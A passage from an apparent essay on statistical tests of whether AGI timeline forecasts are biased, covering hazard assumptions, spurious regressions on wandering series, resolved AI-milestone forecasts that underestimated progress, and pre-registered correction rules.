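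The tester has too much freedom in choosing the hazard. The invented series has a t-statistic of −1.22 with no drift and −3.67 with the drift of two years per year that Laplace's rule implies. After seeing the revisions, a critic who wants to find slow updating can make a respectable argument for a falling hazard, and a defender can do the same for a steeply rising one. The safest choice is the forecaster's own distribution from the start of the period. If the forecaster gave only a median, the tester should choose the hazard before looking at later forecasts, or report the drift at which the conclusion changes.

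The choice of statistical test also matters. Webb simulated 1,000 unbiased forecasts of series that wandered at random, then applied the regression that economists commonly used to test for bias. At the 5% level, it wrongly found bias in 189 of them, almost four times as many as it should have. The regression compared the levels of the forecasts and outcomes, and levels that wander can look related in misleading ways. This is one reason to test revisions instead.

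### Real surprises or predictable errors

If a careful test still rejects the corrected null, AI may have progressed faster than anyone could reasonably have expected, or the forecasters may have made an error that they could have found at the time. Both explanations lead to negative news components of the same size, so correcting for drift cannot show which is right.

Forecasts of other AI milestones are useful here because many have resolved. A question about a benchmark score at the end of a year gets an answer whether progress is fast or slow, so there is no selection by non-arrival. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared such forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected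 slower progress than occurred. Slight overoptimism was mostly limited to company leaders.

Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

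Todd's two reasons for his own slow forecasts illustrate both explanations. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, and the faster trend then continued. He also failed to appreciate that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% could be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He could have corrected this mistake in advance, and his forecasts improved once he had fixed both problems.

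Experiments suggest that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed people clues of varying reliability, and people treated the weakest as about twice as informative as they were. In sports betting and financial options, they also found too much movement long before the outcome and too little close to it. AGI forecasters may therefore have overreacted to individual benchmark results and still underreacted to the much stronger evidence of 2026. Geopolitical forecasters' beliefs moved 20% too much in Augenblick and Rabin's data, which is another reason not to assume that forecasters always update too slowly.

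One practical way to test whether a forecast error is predictable is to correct for it in advance and see whether the forecasts improve. Webb did this with Wharton Econometrics' inflation forecasts, which looked biased over 1970 to 1984. He estimated the bias from the first 25 quarters, adjusted the next forecast, and repeated this with each new quarter. The adjusted forecasts were slightly less accurate than the originals, with a typical error of 1.565 percentage points instead of 1.538. Although the bias was visible afterwards, correcting for it this way would not have helped Wharton at the time.

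AGI forecasts would need a similar rule, written down before the results are known. For example, someone could shorten the wait in every published AI milestone forecast by 20% and compare the adjusted dates with the originals as milestones resolve. If the adjusted dates were consistently more accurate across milestones that depend on different kinds of progress, predictable error would be the likelier explanation. If they were more accurate only during one burst of acceleration, the forecasters might have been surprised again.
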